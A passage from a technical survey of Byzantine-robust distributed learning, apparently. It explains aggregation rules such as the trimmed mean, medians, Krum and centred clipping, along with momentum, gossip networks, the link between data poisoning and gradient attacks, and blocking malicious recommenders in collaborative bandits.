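where x̄ₛ is the average of the reports in S, the sum runs over S, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In words, the squared distance from the rule's output to the average of any n − f reports is at most κ times the average squared spread of those reports. The condition covers every such set because the server doesn't know which one is honest. In the restaurant example, the honest reports have a spread of 0.0002 and the median's squared error is 0.0001, so the ratio is one half. The coefficient κ has to cover the worst possible case.

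No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). An example with ten reports, of which at most two are bad, shows why. Eight are 0 and two are 1. If the eight zeros are the honest reports, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest reports may instead be six zeros and the two ones, with an average of 0.25 and a spread of 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, because the ten reports are the same. Its squared error is then 0.0625, one-third of the spread, so κ is at least 1/3.

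The table gives the known bounds on κ for each rule. In the formulas, q is f/(n − 2f), and the numbers are for n = 10 and f = 2. The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | Upper bound, n = 10, f = 2 | Lower bound, n = 10, f = 2 |
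|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6q(1 + q) | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + q)² | 7.11 | 1 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + q)² | 7.11 | 1 |
| Krum | (1 + √2)²(1 + q) | 7.77 | 1 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | (1 + q)·(√((n−2f)/(n−f)) + √(2f/(n−f)) + f/(n−f))² | 4.43 | 1.33 |

The trimmed mean does well because any false value it keeps lies between honest values it cut from the two ends. One of those honest values is at least as far from the honest average as the false one, so the spread of the honest values limits the damage. As bad reports become rarer, q approaches zero and so does the trimmed mean's κ.

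For the two medians and Krum, κ never falls below 1/3, even if only one report is bad. Suppose four honest agents report −1, four honest agents report +1, and two liars also report +1. The average of the honest reports is 0, but all three rules return +1, while the trimmed mean returns 1/3.

Bareilles and colleagues define κ\* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. They found that the earlier bound for Krum, 6(1 + q), was not tight, and they gave the first proof that MultiKrum, which practitioners already preferred to Krum, is robust. There is still a gap between MultiKrum's bounds. As bad reports become rare, the upper bound in the table approaches 1, while the lower bound approaches 0. The universal limit f/(n − 2f) still holds, and Krum's κ still doesn't shrink towards zero.

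NNM can improve the weaker rules. Any two sets of n − f reports differ in at most f members, so averaging over such large sets brings the honest reports closer together and doesn't move their average far. Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has coefficient κ, using NNM first gives a coefficient of at most

(8f/(n − f))·(κ + 1)

Mixing lowers the upper bound for the median from 4.17 to 0.84 when two reports in a hundred are bad, but raises it from 7.11 to 16.2 when two in ten are bad. The proof therefore supports mixing when bad reports are rare, but gives little evidence about small groups with many liars.

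### Robustness in expectation, and clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues use a related definition, in which a share δ of the reports is bad and the good reports are independent random vectors, with an expected squared distance of at most ρ² between any two. A rule is *(δmax, c)-robust* if, for every δ up to δmax, the expected squared distance between its result and the average of the good reports is at most c·δ·ρ². The rule's breakdown point is δmax, and c measures how accurate the rule is below it.

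The error must therefore shrink in proportion to the share of bad reports, which (f, κ)-robustness doesn't require. Allouah and colleagues show that an (f, κ)-robust rule meets the other definition with c = κn/(2f). With two bad reports in a thousand, this gives c ≈ 3 for the trimmed mean and c ≈ 1,000 for the median. Karimireddy and colleagues also show that an error of order δρ² is unavoidable, so adding workers doesn't help if the share of bad ones stays the same.

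This stricter definition matters because rules that look for the middle can fail even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after making each class half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest workers each computed a gradient from one image at a time. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75% of the images, because gradients from the other eight looked like outliers. The trimmed mean didn't have this problem. Lopsided noise causes a similar error. One distribution in the paper has a mean of 1.5 but a median of 1.26, and collecting more reports doesn't close that gap. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to a bell curve.

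Karimireddy and colleagues propose *centred clipping* instead. The server starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and computes how far each report is from it. It shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ, then adds the average difference to v. Suppose the newcomer starts from 0.5 and sets τ at 0.2. The five honest differences, from 0.08 to 0.12, stay as they are, and each 100 counts as a difference of 0.2. The new estimate is 0.5 + (0.5 + 0.4)/7 ≈ 0.63. A minority of unusual but honest reports still counts, and each liar can contribute at most 0.2/7 in either direction. The method takes on the order of dn operations. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it is (δmax, c)-robust with δmax = 0.1 and c = 4,000. They didn't try to optimise these constants, but the current guarantee is weak and applies only if at most one worker in ten is bad.

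### From one step to a trained model

A server trains a model in many steps, and a small error at each one might add up. Let h(x) be the average error of the honest workers when the model has parameters x, and ∇h(x) its gradient. Assume that h is smooth, meaning that moving the parameters some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. If the server moves by 1/L times its combined report Rₜ, then

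h(xₜ₊₁) ≤ h(xₜ) − ‖∇h(xₜ)‖²/(2L) + ‖Rₜ − ∇h(xₜ)‖²/(2L)

The second term is the progress that the true gradient guarantees, and the third is how much of that progress the aggregation error can undo. Suppose the average squared spread of the honest gradients never exceeds G². An (f, κ)-robust rule then keeps the squared aggregation error to at most κG², so the model improves whenever its squared gradient exceeds κG². Adding up T steps shows that the average squared gradient is at most κG² + 2L(h(x₀) − h\*)/T, where h\* is the lowest possible error.

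The server never sees ∇h, so in the version that Allouah and colleagues analyse, it keeps the model for which Rₜ was shortest. They prove that this model, x̂, satisfies

‖∇h(x̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(h(x₀) − h\*)/T

The last term fades as training goes on, but the first one remains. For a trimmed mean with two bad workers in ten, the first term can be as large as 10.7G², more than ten times the honest spread, so the theorem promises little. With two in a hundred it is about 0.5G². If the honest workers all hold the same data and compute exact gradients, G is zero, and any rule with a finite κ will eventually bring the gradient as close to zero as the server likes. (A zero gradient doesn't prove that the model is the best possible one, because it may be stuck at a local minimum.)

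The argument uses only the size of the aggregation error, not how the liars caused it. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) builds on this by treating the problem as optimisation with inexact gradients, so researchers can reuse existing proofs instead of writing new ones for the Byzantine case.

### Small lies, repeated

Bad workers can hide in the noise from estimating each gradient on a random sample of data. Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is 0.1, and honest estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Five of the 25 workers are bad, and they all send −0.9. Their reports look ordinary, since about three of the 20 honest workers will report something lower. But the mean of all 25 reports is now −0.1 on average, and the median about −0.2, so using either one, the server will on average move the parameter the wrong way. If the bad workers do the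 same in every round, the errors accumulate.

A rule without memory can't prevent this. Karimireddy and colleagues consider any method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in every round. All the rules in the table have this property when the server applies them afresh each time. They prove that such a method can still have an error of order at least δσ²/μ however long it trains, where σ² is the variance of the noise and μ measures how sharply the function curves around its minimum. This holds even for simple bowl-shaped functions, provided there are enough workers.

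In a single round, the same 25 numbers could come from 20 honest workers and five liars, or from 25 honest workers whose noise is lopsided. Names help distinguish these cases over several rounds, because honest noise puts different workers at the extremes, while the liars' errors always come from the same five. This requires the set of bad workers to stay fixed. If different workers could be bad in each round, the same lower bound would apply to every method, with or without memory. Registering participants in advance makes it harder for bad workers to change identities.

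Karimireddy and colleagues repair the problem with *momentum*, a running average that many training methods already use. Each worker i keeps a vector mᵢ, updates it with its new gradient gᵢ, and sends mᵢ to the server:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)·gᵢ + β·mᵢ

With β = 0.99, a worker averages over roughly its last hundred gradients. The noise in honest gradients is independent from round to round, so averaging cuts its variance by a factor of about 100 and its standard deviation from 1 to about 0.1. The honest reports cluster around 0.1, so a report of −0.9 is ten standard deviations away. To stay within one standard deviation, the bad workers can report nothing lower than 0. The median is then about 0.07, which has the right sign.

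The true gradient also changes as the model moves, so the server has to take small steps for the average to stay relevant. With suitable step sizes, and with honest workers who draw from the same data, the average squared gradient falls roughly as

√((σ²/T)·(1/n + δ))

More rounds eventually remove the error. More workers reduce only the 1/n part, so the bad workers still slow training down.

To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers for 100 passes through the data. Each worker used batches of 32 images, small enough to make the gradients noisy and bad ones harder to detect. Five bad workers flipped bits, flipped labels, or used "a little is enough", which hides small errors within the variation among honest workers. Eleven bad workers used a fourth attack, inner-product manipulation, which tries to make the combined gradient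 point the wrong way. The researchers compared the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping, each with different amounts of momentum.

Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate with every rule, especially against the two subtler attacks. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests, and performed nearly as well as training without attackers. The theorem about clipping covers only up to 10% bad workers, while the experiments had 20% or 44%. But the experiments tested only four attacks, so they don't show that clipping would withstand others.

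Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the theory to noisy workers with different data. Ignoring constant factors, the squared gradient that remains after long training is

without momentum: (κσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²)

with momentum: κG²/(1 − κB²)

where B describes how far honest disagreement grows with the size of the gradient, and κB² must be less than 1. They also prove matching lower bounds, so a better analysis can't remove these errors. Momentum eliminates the part due to noise, as Karimireddy and colleagues found for workers with the same data, but doesn't speed up the rest of the convergence. The earlier result with κG² still stands as the case B = 0. What remains comes from honest disagreement, the subject of the next section.

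Allouah and colleagues tested NNM with momentum on MNIST. They gave each worker a very different mix of digits, and four of the 17 workers were bad. The table shows each rule's accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone (%) | After NNM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 75.2 |
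| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 79.0 |

Krum alone did no better than guessing among ten digits. NNM raised the trimmed mean's accuracy by more than 50 points even though it worsens the rule's proven κ, so this worst-case coefficient is a poor guide to how a rule will perform against known attacks. But against the "a little is enough" attack, NNM lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they overstate how well every method performed.

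### Networks without a server

In a network without a server, each worker keeps its own copy of the model and shares it with its neighbours. Under ordinary *gossip*, each worker repeatedly moves its copy towards those of its neighbours. If everyone is honest and the network is connected, all the copies converge to their original average. But a Byzantine worker can send different models to different neighbours, and the honest workers then spread the resulting errors.

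In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) propose a general scheme. Worker i subtracts each neighbour's copy from its own, combines the differences with a robust rule F, and updates its copy:

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ − η·F(xᵢ − xⱼ for all neighbours j)

where η sets the size of the move. A server has no report that it knows to be honest, but here a worker can measure its neighbours against its own copy. The authors' practical rule, CS₊, resembles centred clipping. If each worker has at most b bad neighbours and all links count equally, CS₊ shortens the longest differences to the length of the 2b-th longest, then adds them all up.

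One-third is again the limit when every worker is connected to every other. Suppose two of six workers are bad, and of the four honest ones, two hold the value 0 and two hold 1. The bad workers report 0 to the first pair and 1 to the second. Each worker in the first pair then sees four zeros, including its own, and two ones. The two ones could have come from the bad workers, in which case all four honest workers would already agree on 0 and any move would make things worse. So the first pair has to stay at 0. By the same reasoning, the second pair has to stay at 1, and the honest workers never agree.

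In sparser networks, the number of bad workers matters less than where they are. Gaucher and colleagues measure the network by its *algebraic connectivity*, which is small when few links join one part of the honest network to the rest. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with each worker's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. They call a method robust if the exchange leaves the honest copies closer, on average, to their original average. If we know only that the connectivity is at least μ and that no honest worker has more than b bad neighbours, no method can guarantee this when 2b ≥ μ.

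When everyone is linked to everyone else, μ equals the number of honest workers and b the number of bad ones, so the condition 2b < μ gives the familiar limit that fewer than one-third of the workers can be bad. If eight honest workers form a ring, μ is about 0.59, and one bad neighbour rules out a general guarantee. A particular network may still tolerate more bad neighbours than the condition allows, because the theorem shows only that some network with the same μ and b will fail.

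CS₊ has a proven guarantee when 4b < μ, which allows up to one-fifth bad workers in a full network. Gaucher and colleagues calculate that, with 100 honest workers, the proven limit for an earlier method would be about one bad worker in ninety. If workers knew which neighbours were honest, a version of clipping would reach the one-third limit, but it is not known whether a practical rule can do so.

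This guarantee doesn't require the honest workers to stay within the range of their original values in every direction. That stricter goal would need at least (d + 2)f + 1 workers, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of bad workers. With a million parameters and one bad worker, that is more than a million workers.

Repeated exchanges bring the honest copies together, but they also give the bad workers more chances to shift the average. In a fully connected network of 16 honest workers and two bad ones, one exchange with CS₊ is guaranteed to at least halve the average squared error. If the workers continue until they agree, their common value is only guaranteed to have a squared error of at most eight times the original spread. A trusted server avoids this build-up because it can send everyone the same result after one round.

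Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack for sparse networks, in which the bad workers find where the network is most weakly connected and push the two sides apart. In a test on MNIST, this attack damaged three other gossip methods more than two existing attacks did, while CS₊ remained highly resilient.

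## Why honest disagreement limits robust aggregation

Momentum removes the error from noise, but not the error from honest workers holding different data. An example with three reports shows why no rule can remove the error from differing data.

Three diners score the Lantern 0, 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The newcomer knows that at most one score is false, and she wants the mean score of the honest diners. If the Lantern's owner wrote the 1, the honest scores are 0 and 0, with a mean of 0. If a rival wrote one of the zeros, the honest scores are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. She sees the same three numbers in both cases, so any rule returns the same estimate r in both. The errors in the two cases, |r| and |r − 0.5|, add up to at least 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more.

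Choosing r at random doesn't help, because the expected errors also add up to at least 0.5. Asking 300 diners doesn't help either if 200 say 0, 100 say 1 and up to 100 may be lying. Asking the same three diners every week also doesn't help, because they would give the same answers.

The answer 0.25 minimises the larger error, but an (f, κ)-robust rule must return 0, because it has to be exact whenever the honest reports agree and the two zeros may be the honest ones. If the honest scores are 0 and 1, the rule's squared error is 0.25, which equals their spread, so κ must be at least 1. This matches the minimum that Allouah and colleagues proved, f/(n − 2f), which is 1 when one of three reports is bad.

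The argument rests on five premises:

- One score may be false. If the newcomer knew that all three were honest, she would take their mean, 1/3.
- She doesn't know which one. Proof that the 1 was honest would leave only 0.5, or 1/3 if nobody lied. Proof that a particular 0 was honest wouldn't help, because either of the other scores could still be false.
- Honest scores can be far apart. If she knew that they never differed by more than 0.5, the 1 would have to be false and the answer would be 0.
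- She has only the scores. A dinner at the Lantern would give her evidence that no reviewer controls.
- She wants the honest mean. If any figure between the lowest and highest honest scores would do, 0 would be right in both cases.

Extra information could remove any of the first four premises, while the fifth depends on the learner's goal. Researchers in robust training have focused on the third premise, studying how much a learner can guarantee when honest agents disagree by no more than a known amount.

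### When disagreement grows with the error

The guarantees in the previous section mostly assumed that the spread of honest gradients never exceeds a constant G². Simple problems can break this assumption. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues give the example of two honest workers fitting a single number x. The first worker's error is x²/2, and the second worker's error doesn't depend on x. Their gradients are x and 0, so the spread is x²/4, which exceeds any constant when x is large enough.

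The average gradient, x/2, grows at the same rate. Allouah and colleagues therefore use *(G, B)-dissimilarity*, which requires that for every x

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇hᵢ(x) − ∇h(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇h(x)‖²

where hᵢ is the error of honest worker i, h is the average of these errors, and the sum runs over the n − f honest workers. G limits their disagreement at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. B limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the average gradient grows. The two workers above satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

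Allouah and colleagues prove a limit for smooth errors whose average curves upwards everywhere with curvature at least μ. If G is positive, an algorithm can guarantee a model within ε of the lowest honest error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The first condition gives the breakdown point. The second gives an error that remains even below the breakdown point, however long the server trains. The table shows how the factor multiplying G²/(8μ) grows with B².

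| B² | Breakdown point | Factor with 20 of 100 bad | Factor with 24 of 100 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The proof extends the example of the three scores to n workers. For f of the workers, the best model is a distant point z, and for another f it is 0. The remaining n − 2f workers also do best at 0, but their error barely rises as the model moves toward z. Either group of f may be the Byzantine one. If it is the group at z, the best model for the honest workers is 0, but if it is the group at 0, the best model is close to z, because the remaining workers' error is too flat to shift it much. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so its error in one of them grows with the distance to z.

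Only the limit on honest disagreement stops z from being arbitrarily far away. Suppose the honest workers are the f at z and the n − 2f indifferent ones. Far from the best model, the first group reports some large gradient a, and the second reports almost nothing. The average is a·f/(n − f), and the spread divided by the squared average is (n − 2f)/f. If B² is at least this large, or equivalently if f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²), the condition allows the indifferent workers' losses to be arbitrarily flat, and z can move away without limit. Below that share of bad workers, B limits how flat those losses can be, so the error stays finite.

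A matching guarantee exists in principle. Gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule works whenever κB² < 1, and with the smallest possible κ this condition becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). But Allouah and colleagues know of no rule with that κ. With two bad workers in ten, the theoretical limit is B² < 3, while the trimmed mean's proven κ of 2.67 gives a guarantee only for B² < 0.375. Nearest-neighbour mixing achieves the best possible order of error, but has a lower breakdown point. The guaranteed speed of convergence also falls in proportion to 1 − κB², and whether this slowdown is avoidable is an open question.

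Allouah and colleagues tested where training fails in practice. They gave each of ten honest workers MNIST images of a single digit, then added between one and nine Byzantine workers that reversed the sign of their gradients. The server trained a logistic regression model for 500 steps, applying NNM followed by either the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed when around a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, far short of one half. According to the paper's main text, the failure came just above a quarter, which would mean four Byzantine workers out of 14, but according to its appendix, it came below a quarter, which would mean at most three out of 13.

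This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm the formula. The researchers had no independent measurement of B for these data, and the rules may have failed because their κ was too large, not because no rule could have succeeded. Another experiment used a regression task in which seven honest workers held one data point each. Training using NNM with the trimmed mean converged under each of four attacks, even with a larger share of bad workers (three of ten, or 30%). The number of bad workers a system can withstand therefore depends on the learning problem as well as on the rule.

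### The error that training cannot remove

In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) divide a method's error into a part that disappears with enough training and a part that remains. They study the case B = 0 and show that if only the coefficient κ of the server's rule is known, the remaining gradient can have length of order √κ·G, whatever training method uses the rule. The previous section's upper bound of 4κG² on the squared gradient matches the square of this length up to a constant factor.

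The bound concerns the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better. A 2022 result by Karimireddy and colleagues shows that even the best rule that ignores workers' identities leaves a gradient of order √δ·G, where δ is the share of bad workers. Changing the rule can reduce the error, but no such rule eliminates it while honest workers disagree.

Shi and colleagues also calculate how much training the other part of the error requires. For general smooth problems, the number of rounds needed to bring it down to ε grows in proportion to

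(σ²/ε⁴)·(κ + 1/m)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and m is the number of honest workers. (A further term, which doesn't depend on the noise, is the same for one worker as for many.) A worker training alone would need about σ²/ε⁴ rounds, and 98 honest workers who trusted one another would need 98 times fewer. With two bad workers among 100, the trimmed mean's κ is at most about 0.13, so the same 98 would need about seven times fewer rounds than a lone worker. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show why adding workers eventually stops helping: the 1/m term shrinks, and κ doesn't.

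Shi and colleagues designed a method that matches these lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. It uses variance reduction, which lowers the noise in the gradient estimates. For problems with a single bowl-shaped minimum, their upper and lower bounds still differ by factors that depend on how unevenly the bowl curves. Shi and colleagues don't cover positive B, for which Ruan and colleagues later derived the remaining error.

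### False data instead of false gradients

A company can prevent anyone from sending an arbitrary vector by collecting its users' data and computing the gradients itself. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that this precaution does little to overcome the limits above in many systems that personalise their models.

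In such a system, each user i has a personal model θᵢ, and everyone shares a model x. Training minimises

Σ [hᵢ(θᵢ) + R(x, θᵢ)]

where hᵢ measures how badly θᵢ fits user i's data, and the penalty R keeps personal models close to the shared one. Common choices for R are the squared distance λ‖x − θᵢ‖² and the plain distance λ‖x − θᵢ‖. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that any user who supplies enough honest data will get a personal model as close as he likes to the one he prefers, whatever data the others supply. They call this *local PAC\* learning* and prove that linear and logistic regression have the property.

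Suppose one user can pull the shared model to a target of his choice by sending false gradients that converge to a fixed value. He can then find a false personal model that would produce almost the same gradient if he followed the protocol, label a large dataset with that model's answers, and submit it. The system learns the false model as his personal one, just as it would learn an honest user's preferences, and the shared model ends up as close to the target as he likes. The converse also holds, so false gradients and false data can reach the same targets. The proof requires each hᵢ to be convex and the step size to be constant. It doesn't cover deep networks in general, where many parameter settings compute the same function, but it essentially applies to retraining only the last layer.

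Farhadkhani and colleagues also describe a simple attack, the *counter-gradient attack*. The attacker works out what the others sent in the last round, assumes they will send it again, and cancels it. Suppose the model has one parameter, the server subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the gradients, and the last round moved the parameter from 1.0 to 0.8. The gradients then added up to 2. The attacker sent −1, so the others sent 3. To move the parameter from 0.8 to 2.0, he needs a sum of −12, so he sends −15. He needs to know only the step sizes, the last two shared models and his own previous gradient.

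Under the squared penalty, with smooth convex errors and small enough steps, this attack brings the shared model exactly to the target, even if one attacker faces many honest users. In a test on MNIST, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted every 0 labelled as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded against the squared penalty, and also succeeded by poisoning data, using only 2,000 images against the honest users' 60,000. The chosen images lay close to the boundary between labels, where each label gives the most information about the model that produced it.

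The attack failed against the plain distance, because the penalty's gradient has length at most λ however far away the false model is. This limits each user's pull as the geometric median does. But even a good defence can't remove all of the attacker's influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues used the equivalence to extend impossibility results from gradient attacks to poisoned data. Let C be the largest possible distance between the shared model and the average honest preference, divided by the largest distance between two honest preferences. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a C below F/(N − F), even with unlimited honest data. If half or more are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on C. For three users with one malicious, the lower limit is 1/2, which is the error a robust rule makes on the scores 0, 0 and 1 when the 1 is honest.

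### Does robustness cancel the gains from collaboration?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, make the broader claim that a participant can be safe from manipulation only if she has nothing to learn from the others. Part of their argument concerns rules based on an update's distance from some reference point.

1. The rule measures how far each update is from a reference point, such as the participant's own update, and accepts it if the distance is below a threshold δ.
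2. The rule is robust only if it accepts every benign update and rejects every malicious one.
3. Choosing a reference and threshold that separate the two perfectly takes the same knowledge as recognising which updates improve the model.
4. Someone who can recognise good updates can find them by searching, if we ignore how long this takes, and so can train the best possible model alone.

If the rule is imperfect, the attacker can stay just inside the threshold. Raynal and Troncoso argue that he can shift the model by up to δ in every round, and so by up to δτ after τ rounds. Lowering δ slows down honest participants as well as the attacker.

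In a test on MNIST, two of 20 participants were malicious and tried to set every parameter to zero. Under a peer-to-peer form of clipping with δ = 0.5, honest participants learned nothing in 50 rounds, even when nobody attacked. With δ = 5 they learned quickly, but the attackers gained almost complete control within the same 50 rounds. In another test, participants learned to predict diabetes from medical records, and two of the ten were malicious. The final models predicted "no diabetes" for everyone. Because most people in the test data didn't have diabetes, the error rate was 32%, as good as the best published result for that set-up.

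The second premise is stronger than robust aggregation requires. In the previous section, five honest diners gave figures from 0.58 to 0.62. If two liars had said 0.63, a distance-based filter would probably have accepted their reports and so failed Raynal and Troncoso's test. Yet the mean of all seven reports would have been 0.609, less than 0.01 from the honest diners' mean. A newcomer who knew nothing about the restaurant would have learned almost everything the honest diners could tell her without identifying either liar.

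The inference from being able to filter updates to being able to learn alone also has a gap. Raynal and Troncoso express robustness and learning as two games. In the first, the participant must say whether an update is benign, and may consult other people's updates as well as her own data. In the second, she must produce a near-perfect model from her own data alone. She could win the first game with the others' help and still lose the second. For instance, if the two liars say 100, accepting only reports within 0.05 of the median separates honest reports from false ones perfectly, even though the newcomer has no information of her own. She relies on the assumption that most reports are honest, from which she can learn nothing about the Lantern until the reports arrive.

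An attacker's influence also doesn't have to build up at δ per round, because honest workers compute new gradients as the model moves and pull it back. With a trusted server and an (f, κ)-robust rule, the limit of 4κG² on the squared gradient doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Shi and colleagues similarly show that defending against bad workers reduces the gain from collaboration but doesn't eliminate it. In the MNIST tests where everyone had similar data, honest participants kept learning under attack, and Raynal and Troncoso extrapolated from a trend over 50 rounds when they predicted that the attackers would eventually win.

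Still, their failures are a warning about what these guarantees are worth in practice. When each participant held a different mix of digits, none of the three rules they tested allowed any learning under attack. The theory offers little comfort there, because G is large and the permitted error grows with it. In another test, one malicious car out of 11 led two of the rules to produce models that always steered straight ahead. (The overall error in that test was about twice the published figure, but the researchers trained for 300 rounds instead of 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.)

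Raynal and Troncoso make a related argument about rules that accept or reject an update based on its behaviour, such as whether it raises the error rate on the participant's own test data. A participant with a small or unrepresentative dataset has the most to learn from others but is the worst at judging their updates. In one experiment, a participant who held a random 10% of the MNIST training data accepted about a third of the harmful updates, although nobody was attacking. One who had seen only two of the ten digits did worse. Their account of the trade-off seems right, but their proof sketch shows only that learning and judging both depend on how representative the data are, not that one is proportional to the other. A participant who judges updates poorly can still gain from collaboration if the harmful ones she accepts do limited damage.

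Raynal and Troncoso also make a weaker claim that still holds, which is that participants who learn from others always run some risk of manipulation. The three restaurant scores lead to the same conclusion when honest people disagree. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on its size and on the application. Raynal and Troncoso suggest that it may be tolerable in advertising but not in medicine.

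### Honest people who look like outliers

So far, the harm from honest disagreement has been an error in the average, but it may fall mainly on a few people. Suppose 100 honest diners review the Lantern. Eighty-five give it 9 out of 10, and 15 vegetarians give it 3 because it serves them only side dishes. The mean is 8.1. A trimmed mean that allows for 15 liars drops the 15 lowest and 15 highest scores and returns 9. This is a good result by the standards of the previous section, with a squared error of 0.81 against an honest spread of 4.59. But the trimming removes every vegetarian's score, and a vegetarian newcomer who relies on the result will be badly disappointed.

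If we assumed fewer liars, the trimmed mean would give the vegetarians some weight, but it would give the same weight to 15 paid reviewers who wrote the same scores. The assumed number of bad reports therefore also determines how large an unusual minority must be before a trimmed mean gives it any weight.

Keeping a record of what each worker sent in earlier rounds doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. The record exposes small, repeated lies because they keep coming from the same workers, but an honest worker with unusual data also stands out in the same way every round. A longer record is stronger evidence that such a worker is different, but it doesn't show whether the worker is lying.

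Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that discarding outliers can amount to ignoring minority views, which they consider unethical in applications such as content moderation. Users disagree about which words are abusive, and there may be no correct answer to check their labels against, so a manipulator can always claim that his are sincere. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend accepting only data with a cryptographic signature from a known source, because fake accounts are easy to create. Facebook reported removing about six billion of them in 2019. Signatures can keep one person from posing as many, but a real user can still sign labels he doesn't believe.

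If the 15 vegetarians could find one another, they could compute their own average instead. The newcomer would then have to decide which group she belongs to, and a paid reviewer could claim to be a member of that group too. A later section examines what such groups can guarantee.

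## Checking recommended actions by trying them

The rules in the last two sections compare reports only with one another, so they work only if most of the reports are good. The learner can also check a recommended action by trying it herself. A reported average is harder to check, because she has to eat at the restaurant often enough to form her own average, and by then she no longer needs the report.

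Testing a tip adds to the learner's regret. Suppose again that the best restaurant serves a good meal eight times in ten and the others six times in ten. By the rough estimate in the first section, a learner makes about 66 visits to an inferior restaurant in a thousand dinners, so she loses about 13 good meals by testing one false tip. She would lose 200 by following it for all thousand dinners. Testing therefore limits the harm from a single false tip, whatever the motive behind it. But a liar can send many false tips, and in a town with 100 restaurants he has 99 inferior ones to recommend.

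### Dividing up the town

Vial and colleagues study n honest agents and m malicious ones, any of whom can contact any other. The honest agents all face the same K arms, but each plays separately and tries to minimise her own regret. For example, the arms could be 100 restaurants and the honest agents 20 diners. An earlier method, designed for agents who all cooperate, works as follows.

1. Each diner receives five *sticky arms*, which are restaurants she keeps in play permanently. Between them, the 20 diners cover the whole town.
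2. She adds two more restaurants, which gives her an *active set* of seven. She chooses among the seven by the UCB rule, with a bonus of √(a·ln t / s) after s visits. The constant a is 2 in UCB1 and 4 in the simulations below.
3. Her dinners fall into phases of increasing length. In the simulations, phase j ends at dinner j², so phase 10 ends at dinner 100 and phase 100 at dinner 10,000. The end of a phase is a *communication epoch*, when she asks one other diner, chosen at random, for a recommendation.
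4. An honest diner names the restaurant she visited most in the phase that has just ended.
5. If the recommended restaurant is new to the diner who asked, it replaces whichever of her two extra restaurants she visited less.

If everyone is honest, the diner whose sticky arms include the best restaurant eventually recognises it and recommends it, and the recommendation spreads to the others. After that, each diner explores only a handful of restaurants instead of 100.

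A single malicious agent cancels this benefit. Suppose he recommends restaurants at random. In each phase, a diner asks him with probability 1/20, and he names any particular bad restaurant with probability 1/100, so she hears of it from him with probability 1/2,000. But the phases never end, so every bad restaurant keeps returning to her active set. Each time, the UCB rule makes her visit it until she has enough evidence against it. In the long run she tests every restaurant in town, and her regret is again of order K·log T/Δ. Adding honest diners doesn't help. The agent doesn't need to be clever either, since a broken machine that sent random numbers would do the same damage.

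### Blocking for longer and longer

Vial and colleagues add a rule that a diner stops consulting a person if she tries his recommended restaurant for a phase and it isn't the one she visits most. If this happens at dinner t, the block lasts until dinner t². A liar whose recommendation fails this test at dinner 100 is blocked until dinner 10,000, and if another fails then, he is blocked until dinner 100,000,000.

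A permanent block would shut out honest diners, because they also give bad tips early on. A block of fixed length would be too mild. If it lasted a thousand dinners, a liar could return about a thousand times in a million dinners and recommend all 99 bad restaurants repeatedly. Vial and colleagues compare their rule to those of websites such as Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and then 365 days for successive violations.

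With this rule, regret is at most of order

(m + K/n)·log T/Δ

or the single-agent K·log T/Δ, if that is smaller. With K = 100, n = 20 and m = 3, the factor is 3 + 5 = 8, against 100 for a diner on her own. This holds whatever the malicious agents do. They may collude, watch every honest agent's dinners, or give good advice for years to build up trust. Vial and colleagues suspect that the dependence on m is unavoidable, because a liar can behave honestly until late on, and blocking him sooner would mean blocking honest agents who look the same.

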